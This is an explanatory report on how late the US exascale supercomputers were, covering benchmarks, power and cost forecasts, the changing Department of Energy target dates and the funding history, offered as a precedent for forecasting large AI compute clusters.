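# Exascale supercomputer delays as a precedent for large AI compute milestones

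## What exascale means and when a supercomputer counts as delivered

An exascale supercomputer can carry out a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second and hold that speed through a standard test. In 2009 the United States Department of Energy (DOE), which buys and runs the country's largest scientific supercomputers, aimed to have one by 2018. The first, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached that speed in May 2022. The delay is a natural comparison for the large AI clusters that companies are now planning, the networked AI chips on which they train and run models, because both are enormous computers whose sponsors announce dates years ahead. How late exascale was depends on what counts as an operation and what counts as delivery.

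### Operations, HPL and the TOP500

Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number consists of a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. A teraflop is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflop is 10^15, and an exaflop is 10^18. Precision depends on how many bits each number occupies. Double-precision arithmetic uses 64-bit numbers, which keep about sixteen significant decimal digits. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "flop/s" only for 64-bit operations.

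The TOP500, published twice a year since June 1993, is a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a test result. According to *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), its editors wanted measured speeds because the alternative was "often outlandish" estimates for systems that did not work reliably or did not exist. They chose a test called Linpack because it had by far the most published results in the early 1990s.

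Today's version, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, meaning that nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The method is fixed, so the number of operations follows from a formula, roughly (2/3)n^3, and the speed is that number divided by the running time. A machine's best speed on HPL is its Rmax. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes the record run by Aurora, Intel's exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The run solved a system of 28,773,888 equations, which takes about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. At the reported 1.012 exaflops, it must have lasted a little over four hours.

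Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the operations a chip can finish per clock cycle by the clock rate, then adding up the chips. Real programs always fall short of it because processors wait for data and for each other. Among the five exascale machines in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), Rmax ranged from 51 percent of Rpeak on Aurora to 82 percent on JUPITER Booster in Germany. Part of Aurora's gap is deliberate, according to Goto and colleagues, because its peak includes arithmetic units in the central processors, which the benchmark uses for coordination instead. A promise of "an exaflop" can therefore mean two quite different things, depending on whether it refers to Rpeak or Rmax. At Aurora's ratio, a machine with an Rpeak of one exaflop would have an Rmax of about half an exaflop.

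HPL overstates machines' performance because it hardly tests memory. LineShine in Shenzhen, China, the current leader at 2.198 exaflops, reaches only 22 petaflops on a companion benchmark called HPCG, about one percent of its HPL speed. But HPL is a better measure of progress over time than this gap suggests. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the top machine of each year from 1993 to 2014 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific applications on supercomputers. The winning applications ran on average at half the leader's Linpack speed, and the two speeds rose at almost the same rate.

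The table lists the first machine to pass each thousandfold mark, based on *What is an exaflop?*, a short reference page. Frontier's exaflop is dated both May and June 2022 because the June list came out on 30 May.

| Milestone | First machine on the TOP500 | List | Speed on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teraflop (10^12 FLOP/s) | ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.338 teraflops by November 1997 |
| Petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s) | Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops |
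| Exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) | Frontier | June 2022 | 1.102 exaflops |

Exascale machines are still rare. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reported that the November 2026 list has five: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER Booster.

### Why a 16-bit exaflop is not an exaflop

The speeds that companies quote for AI clusters usually refer to low-precision operations, on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which scientific simulations mostly cannot use. Bronson Messer, science director of OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre that runs Frontier, gives the example of a star in OLCF's *Benchmarking Mixed Precision Performance* (2021). Gravity and nuclear fusion push against each other in a star, and the simulation depends on a small difference between large quantities, which coarse rounding can swamp. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding well, and a chip can do far more low-precision operations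 per second than high-precision ones. Chipmakers have therefore added special low-precision units to meet demand from machine learning.

The effect is visible on a single machine. A variant of HPL called HPL-MxP does most of its arithmetic on lower-precision numbers, then repeatedly corrects the answer until it reaches 64-bit accuracy. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* bar this shortcut from the main ranking. Aurora scores 1.012 exaflops on HPL and 11.64 on HPL-MxP, 11.5 times as much. Frontier's first mixed-precision result, in May 2022, was 6.86 exaflops according to ORNL's *Researchers develop open source mixed precision benchmark tool*, about six times its HPL speed at the time. LineShine, which has no accelerator chips, scores only 3.6 times as high on HPL-MxP as on HPL.

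The ratio between HPL-MxP and HPL scores is therefore not fixed. Judging by these three machines, a score of 10 exaflops on HPL-MxP could correspond to anything from 0.9 to 2.8 exaflops on HPL. The ratio also changes with software. Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, went from 0.45 mixed-precision exaflops in 2019 to 1.15 in 2021, and OLCF credits better communication and mathematical libraries for much of the gain. The ratio changes with each generation of chips too. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell processors have lower 64-bit performance than the Hopper processors that preceded them. A buyer who replaces Hopper with Blackwell can therefore gain AI speed but lose HPL speed.

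Summit's 1.15 exaflops came almost a year before Frontier's HPL result, but OLCF said this did not put Summit in the exascale era. insideHPC's *Double Precision CPUs vs Single Precision GPUs* (2021) reached the same conclusion about Perlmutter, a machine in California advertised at 4 exaflops of mixed-precision performance. Both conclusions are right by the standard definition, but much of the delay depends on that definition. It is a mistake to compare an AI cluster's exaflops with Frontier's, but we can still compare how late each project was by its own measure and against its own target date.

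### How the Department of Energy buys a machine

A DOE laboratory signs a contract for a supercomputer before its hardware has been fully designed. The laboratory publishes a request for proposals, vendors bid with chips they expect to have in a few years, and the laboratory picks a bid and negotiates a contract. In April 2018, CORAL, a joint purchasing effort of the Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore laboratories, published the request that led to Frontier. *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear* (Feldman, 2018) described a plan to sign contracts in 2019 and install the first machine in the third quarter of 2021. Feldman could only guess what vendors would offer, for instance that IBM would probably bid its next processor together with whatever Nvidia was selling around 2020.

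The limits on cost, performance and power were much firmer than the designs. Each machine was to cost $400 million to $600 million and reach at least 1,300 petaflops, according to insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018). It could draw no more than 40 megawatts, including storage and cooling, which was the most the three laboratories could supply to a single machine, according to The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*. Congress had not yet provided the money, and Oak Ridge planned to spread the cost of its machine through a lease-to-own arrangement, according to Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018).

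Laboratories also replace their flagship machines slowly, about every five years. The CORAL schedule had Summit and its sister machine Sierra running from 2018 to 2023, and Oak Ridge moved from Titan in 2012 to Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022. If a promised chip comes late or underperforms, a laboratory with a fixed budget and power supply cannot buy twice as many of the older chips, so it has to accept a slower machine or a later date.

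### Four dates of arrival

People say that a supercomputer has "arrived" when workers install the last hardware, when the machine posts its HPL result, when the laboratory formally accepts it from the vendor after contractual tests, or when the laboratory opens it to all users. For Aurora, Intel dates the announcement of completed installation to 22 June 2023, and Goto and colleagues date the exaflop to May 2024. ALCF, Argonne's computing centre, finished acceptance testing in December 2024. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers, Enabling Accelerated Science* (2025) announced the opening on 28 January 2025, nineteen months after installation.

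These events show different things. Installation shows little more than that the suppliers delivered and the building was ready. When the last blade (a tray of processors) went into Aurora, project director Susan Coghlan said the team "still [had] a lot of work to do", according to ALCF's *Argonne installs final components of Aurora supercomputer*.

An HPL result is harder to get because thousands of blades must work together for hours, and a single fault can end the run. But it takes only one successful run, which need not use the whole machine. Aurora's used 9,234 of its 10,624 blades. Acceptance requires more than that. For a later DOE machine, the purchase specification from NERSC (2024), the department's computing centre at Berkeley, has separate sections on acceptance and on reliability and availability. Opening to all users comes last, though selected research teams usually get access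 well before then, partly to find bugs.

The date of the HPL result is the most useful of these for comparing machines across decades, because outsiders can look it up and it has meant nearly the same thing since 1993. However, schedules often promise a different milestone, as the 2018 schedule did when it gave dates for installation. Comparing a promised installation date with the date a machine achieved an exaflop counts ordinary testing as delay, and Aurora's testing took eleven months.

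### Slip, overrun ratio and slower growth

When the promised and actual dates refer to the same event, lateness can be measured in two ways. Slip is the time between the two dates. The overrun ratio is the actual time from the forecast to the event, divided by the predicted time.

Suppose that in January 2030 a laboratory promises a machine for January 2034, and the machine runs in January 2036. The slip is two years, and the overrun ratio is 1.5 because the work took six years instead of four. Suppose also that in January 2033 the laboratory revised the promised date to January 2035. Measured from the revised promise, the slip is only one year, so the laboratory looks more accurate. But the remaining work took three years instead of two, so the overrun ratio is still 1.5, and by that measure the laboratory was just as overconfident as before.

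Slip measures how long people waited. The ratio is better for applying lessons from one forecast to another, because a forecast made ten years ahead has more room to go wrong than one made a year ahead. But the ratio exaggerates short delays when the forecast was short-range. For example, a promise made one month ahead and missed by two months has a ratio of 3.

Neither number shows whether a late machine was a one-off delay or part of a lasting fall in the rate of growth. If the fastest computer doubles in speed every year, a thousandfold gain takes about ten years. If progress stops for two years and then resumes at the old rate, the first thousandfold gain arrives in year 12, the second in year 22, and every later one is also two years late. If the doubling time instead lengthens permanently from 12 months to 14.4, the first gain also arrives in year 12, but the next two arrive in years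 24 and 36, four and six years late.

A temporary pause in growth and a lasting slowdown look identical at the first milestone. Distinguishing them takes more than one late machine. It takes a long series such as the TOP500's, in which Strohmaier and colleagues found a lasting slowdown as early as 2015. The difference between the two grows the further ahead a forecast looks. Adding a flat two years to every projected date assumes a pause, and if growth has in fact slowed, that correction will be too small for all but the nearest dates.

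## What engineers predicted about power, cost and dates

Engineers had worked out what reaching an exaflop would require before the Department of Energy adopted its 2018 target. In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, whether existing trends in technology would make computers a thousand times more capable by 2015. Kogge's panel answered in 2008 that they would not. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the panel's report in full.

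### The 2008 DARPA study

DARPA wanted an exaflop machine that would fit within 20 megawatts and 500 racks (the cabinets that hold computing equipment), as Kogge (2009) summarized the question in *Exascale Computing*. The panel based both limits on a large machine room of the day, allowing for some growth, perhaps a doubling. The 20 megawatts covered only the computing equipment, not its cooling. The panel mostly ignored cost because it saw its job as a study of technology.

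About twenty experts from universities, companies and government agencies met more than ten times in the second half of 2007. They measured what machines of the time could do, collected forecasts for transistors, memory, disks and data links, and used these to sketch machines built from the parts expected in 2015. Two of the sketches extended existing designs, one with powerful commercial processors and the other with small low-power chips like those in IBM's Blue Gene. Both sketches missed the goal, by up to a factor of a thousand.

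The third sketch was designed from scratch. According to *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011), most of the work was done by Bill Dally, then at Stanford and later chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. Dally's chip had 742 simple processor cores running at 1.5 gigahertz and could do about 4.5 teraflops. It ran at half a volt instead of the usual one, which saves a lot of power but makes a chip slower and more prone to errors. With 384 chips to a rack, an exaflop machine would have needed 583 racks and 67 megawatts.

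The projected power was more than three times the limit, even on generous assumptions. The exaflop was a theoretical peak speed (Rpeak), not a measured one. The power figure assumed that only one memory fetch in forty would go to another module, and Kogge later wrote that real programs always go to other modules more often than that.

The panel identified four obstacles, including power and memory. Dally's machine had 3.6 petabytes of memory, or 0.0036 bytes for each operation per second, while designers would ideally like one byte. Adding more memory would have used more power.

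The panel called the next obstacle concurrency. With a clock that ticks 1.5 billion times a second, a machine must perform about 670 million operations per tick to reach 10^18 per second. Some of the work is always waiting for data, so a programmer might have to split a problem into billions of parallel threads. Kogge noted that real applications used only 5 to 10 percent of a machine's peak capacity, and he expected that share to fall as the number of cores rose.

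The last obstacle was resilience, the ability to keep running when parts fail. The design had more than four million chips. The panel added up the expected failure rates of all the components, doubled the total to allow for software and other causes, and got about 1.55 failures an hour, or one every 39 minutes. Supercomputers cope with failures by regularly saving a copy of their memory, called a checkpoint, and restarting from the last one. The panel calculated that with slow disks, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work would take up 23 percent of the machine's time, or 48 percent if it had four times the memory. With flash storage, the loss fell to between 3 and 5 percent. The panel's calculations therefore included a possible solution to this problem, but none for power.

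The panel concluded that an exaflop was possible at around 67 megawatts but not under 20. Kogge said in 2009 that gradual improvement would reach an exaflop "at best 2020ish", and wrote in 2011 that meeting DARPA's goals would take a coordinated effort of a decade or more. Frontier's exaflop in 2022 is consistent with both statements. Kogge's slides gave readers good reason to doubt the official 2018 target from the start.

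### Why power became the limit

For decades, chipmakers could make chips faster without making them hotter by shrinking the transistors. In each clock cycle, a circuit uses energy proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit moves per volt. Power is that energy multiplied by the clock rate. Shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 reduces capacitance and voltage by the same factor and lets the clock run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so it does about 2.8 times as much computing per watt. This is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it in 1974.

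Chip voltages stopped falling in the early 2000s because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. *Exascale Research* (Snir, Gropp and Kogge, 2011) placed the end of falling voltages at the 130-nanometre generation of chips. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, dated the stall in processor speeds to 2004. With voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by one generation improves computing per watt by a factor of only 1.4. If chipmakers had also kept raising clock rates, each generation would have produced twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. They held clocks at a few gigahertz and added more cores instead, which created the concurrency problem.

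An exascale machine performs 10^18 operations per second, so each picojoule (10^-12 joules) used per operation adds one megawatt of power. A 20-megawatt exaflop machine can therefore use 20 picojoules per operation, including the energy for everything needed to support it. This is equivalent to 50 gigaflops per watt.

The arithmetic alone would have fit within this power budget. Kogge put the energy for arithmetic at about 70 picojoules per operation at the time of the study and expected it to fall to 5 to 10 within a decade. But each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, which means moving almost 200 bits, sometimes between chips or across the room. Including this data movement, Kogge's best hope for a conventional design in 2015 was 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, or one to ten gigawatts at an exaflop.

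A more detailed follow-up study also greatly increased the estimated power needs of Dally's design. Snir and colleagues reported that a 2018 processor running the Linpack benchmark would use 475 picojoules on memory access for every 10 on arithmetic. At a total of 485 picojoules per operation, an exaflop machine would draw 485 megawatts, and Kogge accordingly gave a revised figure of about 500 megawatts.

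This revision was far too pessimistic. Titan, which Oak Ridge switched on in 2012, reached 17.6 petaflops on 8.2 megawatts, or 2.1 gigaflops per watt (466 picojoules per operation). It matched the efficiency predicted for 2018 only a year after the prediction came out. The cruder estimate of 67 megawatts was more accurate.

An exaflop is about 57 times Titan's speed, so Titan's technology would have needed 466 megawatts to reach it. In 2013, The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* put the figure at 144 megawatts by multiplying Titan's 8 megawatts by 18, but eighteen Titans would reach only about a third of an exaflop. The article's estimated electricity bill of $450 million a year fits the higher figure better. For a machine running all year, that bill implies a price of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour at 466 megawatts and 36 cents at 144 megawatts.

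Efficiency then improved quickly. Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that took first place on the TOP500 in 2016, ran at 93 petaflops on 15.4 megawatts, according to *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023). At that efficiency, an exaflop machine would have needed 166 megawatts. Frontier managed about 52 gigaflops per watt when it appeared in 2022. *Green HPC* (2024) lists it in 2023 at 1,194 petaflops and 22.7 megawatts, or 19 megawatts per exaflop. Frontier met DARPA's power target seven years after DARPA's date.

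JASON made the most accurate forecast. In April 2013 the group judged that a machine with a peak of one exaflop, using no more than 20 megawatts, could probably be built in six to ten years, or between 2019 and 2023. JASON also warned that such a machine would have too little memory, and too slow a connection to it, for many of the department's programs. This was also correct, as Frontier reaches 14 petaflops on the memory-heavy HPCG benchmark, about one percent of its HPL speed.

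### What an earlier date would have cost

The DARPA panel had set cost aside. Al Geist, a researcher at Oak Ridge, returned to it in an October 2016 talk, *Are Killer Apps Killing Exascale?* (Geist, 2016). The national project was then aiming for 2023, and Geist reported American vendors' answers when asked whether they could deliver sooner. The table compares those answers with Frontier. Frontier's price entry is the range that the 2018 purchasing request allowed for each machine.

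| Year of exascale machine | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (vendors) | $1 billion | 100 MW |
| 2021 (vendors) | $500 million | 60 MW |
| 2023 (vendors) | $250 million | 30 MW |
| 2022 (Frontier) | $400 million to $600 million | 22.7 MW |

The vendors expected both price and power to halve between 2021 and 2023. Interpolating to 2022 gives about $350 million and 42 megawatts. Frontier used about half that much power, but the laboratories had budgeted more than that price. The vendors were too pessimistic about power and probably too optimistic about price, although a budget is only a rough guide to what a machine costs.

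Power also costs nearly $1 million a year per megawatt, at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over five years the 2020 machine would have cost about $1.5 billion to buy and run, and the 2023 machine about $400 million. Geist said that the laboratories could supply only 20 to 30 megawatts in their buildings and were still paying off four-year leases on existing machines.

Geist's slide labelled the 2020 option technologically infeasible, which would mean that no amount of money could have delivered an exascale machine that year. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that started running in 2020, casts doubt on this. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists it at 442 petaflops and 29.9 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a machine 2.3 times as large would have reached an exaflop on about 68 megawatts, well under the vendors' figure of 100, though it might have lost some efficiency at that size. American vendors had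 no such chip to sell, but the technology existed elsewhere in 2020, and no buyer was willing to pay for enough of it to reach an exaflop.

The date depends just as much on the power limit. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer achieved 4.5 gigaflops per watt in 2013 and 65 in 2023, a gain of 31 percent a year. A smooth curve through those two points gives the year when the best technology could have delivered an exaflop within a given power limit.

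| Power allowed for one exaflop | Gigaflops per watt needed | Year on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 10 | 2016 |
| 67 MW | 15 | 2017 |
| 40 MW | 25 | 2019 |
| 20 MW | 50 | 2022 |

Each halving of the power limit delays the date by about two and a half years. The loosest and tightest limits in the table give dates six years apart, which is longer than the four years by which exascale missed its 2018 target. These dates are approximate, because efficiency jumps when a new chip comes out and the most efficient machines are usually small. They also don't account for price. Reaching an exaflop in 2016 would have required buying almost eleven machines the size of TaihuLight and getting them to work as one.

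People who agreed about the technology could still give different dates for an exaflop, because the date depended on how much power the machine could use. The 2008 panel thought an exaflop was possible in 2015 at 67 megawatts, but not at 20. On the curve, the best technology of 2015 would have needed about 130 megawatts, so even the panel's 67-megawatt estimate was optimistic.

The 2018 request for proposals also raised the limit to 40 megawatts, including storage and cooling. Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts for its single exaflop, so it would have failed DARPA's test by a wide margin. The other four exascale machines all use less than 20 megawatts per exaflop.

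### Horst Simon's bet

Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one of the TOP500's editors, gave talks in May 2013 on why exascale would not arrive by 2020. He told Bashor (2014), in *Horst Simon*, that he had bet Thomas Lippert, head of the supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany, $2,000 (or €2,000) that no machine would top the TOP500 with an Rmax above one exaflop by November 2019. Simon was right, as Frontier became the first to do so in mid-2022, two and a half years after that date.

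He argued that growth on the TOP500 could not simply continue along its past trend, and that Congress was not providing enough money. He also correctly predicted, as Kogge and JASON had, that moving data would take more energy than arithmetic and that memory would fall behind processing speed.

Another of Simon's reasons proved wrong. He warned that the benchmark itself would become a burden. An HPL run already occupied a whole petascale machine for 25 to 30 hours, and he expected five or six days at exascale. Aurora's record run took a little over four hours. HPL's running time depends on how large a system of equations the machine can hold in memory. Five and a half days at one exaflop is enough to solve about 89 million equations, which take 64 petabytes to store, close to the 50 petabytes that JASON gave as the target for an exascale machine. Aurora solved 29 million equations, which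 take up only 6.6 petabytes. The runs became short because memory had fallen so far behind computing speed, as Simon had feared.

Simon's main technical argument was that the sharp rise in computing per watt since about 2010 was a one-time gain from switching to accelerators, such as graphics chips, and to "manycore" processors with many simple cores. Without some new technology, he said, "we're maxed out". He put the most efficient system at one to two megawatts per petaflop. At that rate, an exaflop would need one to two gigawatts. His figure was too high even at the time, since Titan needed less than half a megawatt per petaflop.

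Efficiency kept improving. From Titan to Frontier, both of which used graphics chips, computing per watt rose 24-fold in under ten years, or about 40 percent a year. If efficiency had stayed at the 2013 record of 4.5 gigaflops per watt, an exaflop machine would have needed 222 megawatts in 2022. Simon won his bet, but his efficiency argument implied a much longer wait than the one that followed, so the outcome is better evidence for his judgment about the date than for his account of the physics.

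The new technology that Simon had said was necessary did arrive. The Register reported that he and Jack Dongarra, another TOP500 editor, named stacked memory as one of the breakthroughs exascale would need. Stacked memory shortens the distance data has to travel. LineShine's processor now has eight stacks of memory in the same package (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC'26*).

LineShine also shows that separate accelerators were not essential. An earlier projection, cited in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), was that only machines combining different kinds of processor would reach exascale, at up to 100 megawatts. IT-Online reported that LineShine reaches 52 gigaflops per watt, the same as Frontier in 2022, with central processors alone. But each of those processors is a manycore chip of the kind Simon had in mind, with 304 cores. They run at 1.55 gigahertz, close to the clock rate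 in Dally's 2008 sketch. Simon had also been willing to bet that accelerators would power all of the ten fastest machines by 2015. LineShine and Fugaku, which have no accelerators, were both in the top ten in November 2026, when TOP500 (2026) reported no changes in that group since June.

Simon's claim fits the last two years better than the ten years after he made it. JEDI, a small German test system, became the most efficient supercomputer in mid-2024, and TOP500 (2025) still ranked it first a year later, at 72.73 gigaflops per watt. By June 2026 the record had risen to 73.28, a gain of less than one percent in two years. At the earlier rate it would have risen by about 70 percent. The top three systems on the June 2026 efficiency list all use the same Nvidia chip as JEDI.

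64-bit efficiency may be flat more because of what chipmakers choose to build than because of physics. Nvidia gave up some 64-bit speed in its Blackwell chips, and a SoftBank machine in Japan that uses them runs 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision benchmark, as on HPL, its 64-bit counterpart. The ratio for Frontier is 8.4. If chipmakers keep favouring low precision, 64-bit efficiency could stay flat for years while AI chips continue to improve.

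## How the official United States target moved between 2018 and 2023

The Department of Energy's date for its first exascale machine moved from 2018 to 2020, then to 2023, and then back to 2021. Frontier reached an exaflop in May 2022, which was four years after the 2018 date, almost a year after the 2021 date, and a year before the 2023 date.

### The dates in order

In June 2009 DOE asked eight of its national laboratories to plan for exascale computing. They had a draft by the following spring. *A decadal DOE plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*, by Stevens, White and colleagues, set a goal of delivering exascale machines in 2018 and having scientific applications running on them by 2020. A 200-petaflop machine would come first, in 2015.

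By November 2012 the department had dropped its 2018 target. William Harrod, who ran research in its computing office, said at that month's supercomputing conference, "now it's become 2020 but really it is 2022." HPCwire reported that the department was preparing a proposal to Congress that would cost about $1 billion over several years. For the next two years officials avoided naming a single year. *DOE Exascale Initiative* (Kusnezov, Binkley and colleagues, 2013), a briefing for the energy secretary's advisory board, gave the target as "early 2020s".

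The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preliminary Conceptual Design for an Exascale Computing Initiative* (2014) replaced this with a schedule. Funding would start in fiscal year 2016, the laboratories would issue a joint request to vendors in 2019, and the first cabinets would arrive in fiscal 2023. Delivering and checking the whole machine would take up to another year, with acceptance in 2024. The department defined its goal as "capable exascale", meaning a hundred times the sustained performance of Titan and its Livermore counterpart Sequoia, on about 20 megawatts.

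DOE asked its Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee to review the plan, and a subcommittee led by Daniel Reed of the University of Iowa reported in August 2015. The subcommittee's *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* strongly endorsed the plan and did not question the date. Its top recommendation was a detailed management plan with clear authority to make decisions. It also advised DOE to separate essential requirements from aspirations. The subcommittee doubted that a machine could both meet the 20-megawatt limit and have 128 petabytes of memory. It warned that if DOE publicized such numbers too early, people might see the project as a failure for missing them.

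The Exascale Computing Project, which took over the research in 2016, had looser requirements. The Next Platform reported that the project wanted at least two machines delivered in 2023, each solving problems 50 times as fast as Titan and Sequoia on 20 to 30 megawatts. The reduction from 100 times to 50 matters when judging whether DOE beat its 2014 target, because Frontier's first HPL result was 63 times Titan's, which meets the 2016 definition but not the 2014 one. HPL is only a rough stand-in, since both definitions refer to real applications.

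Paul Messina, who led the Exascale Computing Project, announced in December 2016 that the first US exascale machine would now arrive in 2021. *First US Exascale Supercomputer Now On Track for 2021* (Feldman, 2016) reported that acceptance would follow nine months later and that a second machine would arrive in 2022. The project shrank from ten years to seven, mainly because testing applications on the finished machines would now happen after it ended. The project's *ECP Factsheet* (2018) repeated the 2021 date.

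By September 2019 the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had dates for three exascale machines. *Achieve Exascale Computing* (2019) gave 2021 for the first, ordered by Argonne, 2022 for the second, ordered by Oak Ridge, and 2023 for a third at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The department marked its two-year goal as achieved because that goal was only to finish the designs of the first two machines.

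The table compares each forecast with the date of the HPL result, using the middle of the year when a forecast gave only a year. The 2009 forecast, for example, was 9.0 years, and the work took 12.9, a ratio of 1.4.

| Date of forecast | Promise | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | First machine in 2018 | Frontier, May 2022 | 1.4 |
| November 2012 | First machine in 2020 | Frontier, May 2022 | 1.3 |
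| November 2012 (Harrod's "really") | First machine in 2022 | Frontier, May 2022 | 1.0 |
| November 2014 | First machine in 2023 | Frontier, May 2022 | 0.9 |
| December 2016 | First machine in 2021 | Frontier, May 2022 | 1.2 |
| December 2016 | Second machine in 2022 | Aurora, May 2024 | 1.3 |
| September 2019 | Argonne's machine in 2021 | Aurora, May 2024 | 2.6 |
| September 2019 | Oak Ridge's machine in 2022 | Frontier, May 2022 | 1.0 |
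| September 2019 | NNSA's machine in 2023 | El Capitan, November 2024 | 1.4 |

### Which forecast was the original?

Exascale is usually described as four years late, measured from the 2009 goal. It was two years late against Harrod's official date of 2020 and on time against the date he said was more realistic. Against the 2014 plan it was early, by more than the table suggests, because DOE did not expect to run benchmarks until 2024, after acceptance. Using that date lowers the ratio to 0.8. Frontier reached an exaflop four months before the start of the fiscal year in which the 2014 plan expected the first cabinets.

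The 2009 goal is the better test of how far to trust a first announcement. By 2014 the department had effectively missed its 2015 milestone, had five more years of data on chips, and knew that its first date had been wrong. A forecast made with that knowledge should be more accurate. But the 2014 plan is more useful for judging schedules that, unlike the 2009 goal, include a start date for funding and a sequence of purchases.

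In the nearly five and a half years between June 2009 and November 2014, the exascale target slipped by five years. Exascale was nine years away in 2009 and still more than eight and a half years away in 2014. The date got closer only after that. Applying the 2009 goal's eventual ratio of actual to planned time, 1.4, to the 2014 plan would have predicted a machine in late 2026.

The table's short-range forecasts need more caution. If "2021" meant the end of 2021, Aurora's ratio drops from 2.6 to 2.1, while the ratio for the 2009 goal stays at 1.4. Frontier's ratio of 1.0 in the 2019 row is also generous, since the 2018 purchasing schedule called for installing its hardware in 2021. Aurora had already been redesigned to be the 2021 machine when late Intel processors delayed it, so its large overrun is weak evidence about the programme's earlier dates.

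### Missing money

Officials and laboratory leaders often blamed the delays on a lack of money, and spending was small at first. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Draft Minutes* (2010) record DOE inviting proposals for exascale software, chip design and data research, worth about $20 million a year in total. When a committee member asked what the whole effort would cost, David Brown of Livermore replied that DOE's weapons computing programme had cost $611 million a year.

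By late 2013 DOE was paying chip and computer makers about $44 million a year for exascale research. *Exascale Update* (Harrod, 2013) lists two-year contracts worth $62.4 million for processors, memory and storage, and $25.4 million for the networks connecting them. A draft House bill that year would have provided $110 million a year for two years, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience Policy Monthly Review*. In fiscal 2019 the Exascale Computing Project alone received $232 million, a quarter of the computing office's budget (Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, *ASCAC minutes*, 2018). The project also paid for software and applications, so hardware research funding grew less than these totals imply.

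Congress was only partly to blame, since it could hardly fund a programme whose plan it had not seen. In December 2011 it ordered DOE to submit a plan for exascale, but at a hearing in May 2013 Representative Randy Weber complained that the plan was 15 months overdue. Rick Stevens of Argonne, co-chair of the laboratories' planning committee, said the internal process for releasing the plan had delayed it. Dona Crawford of Livermore said that process was between DOE and the White House budget office, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *America's Next Generation Supercomputer* (2013).

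Funding was still uncertain when DOE published the 2023 date. Harrod's *Exascale Update* (2014) showed a project schedule marked "Exascale Funding ?", and the plan rated insufficient funding as a highly likely risk. Bio-IT World's *Coming by 2023 an exascale supercomputer in the U.S* (2014) noted that the plan would have to survive two presidential and four congressional elections. The plan survived the first of these, and the department brought the date forward. Messina told The Next Platform that the earlier machine would need additional funding.

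The funding dates support the money explanation. The 2014 plan allowed seven years from the start of funding to the first cabinets. In November 2012 HPCwire expected no money before October 2013. Seven years after that is October 2020, which matches the official date at the time. Funding that began in fiscal 2016 would put the first cabinets in late 2022 or 2023. A 2018 machine would have needed full funding by 2011, when the department was spending far too little.

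### Unready technology

This arithmetic does not account for the fact that chips were improving during the same years, regardless of who paid for the research. At the growth rate described earlier, the best technology could not deliver an exaflop on 20 megawatts until 2022. An exascale machine in 2018 would have needed either much more power or research that made chips improve faster than they did.

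DOE knew about the problem by 2013, when Kusnezov and colleagues told the secretary's advisers that there was "no obvious path" to exascale on a reasonable amount of power by about 2020. In *Statement of Rick Stevens*, Stevens (2013) said that power use had to fall by a factor of 50, and that industry was on course for a factor of five, leaving research to supply the other factor of ten. Computing per watt rose 24-fold from Titan to Frontier. Federal research may have supplied the improvement beyond a factor of five, or Stevens, who was asking for research money at the time, may have underestimated industry's progress.

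Estimates of the power needed to reach an exaflop by scaling up existing designs also varied widely. At the May 2013 hearing, Crawford said it would take 100 megawatts and Stevens said nearly a gigawatt. Six months later, Harrod put it at about 300 megawatts. Titan's measured efficiency implied 466 megawatts, so Crawford's estimate was far too low and Stevens's was about twice as high as it should have been.

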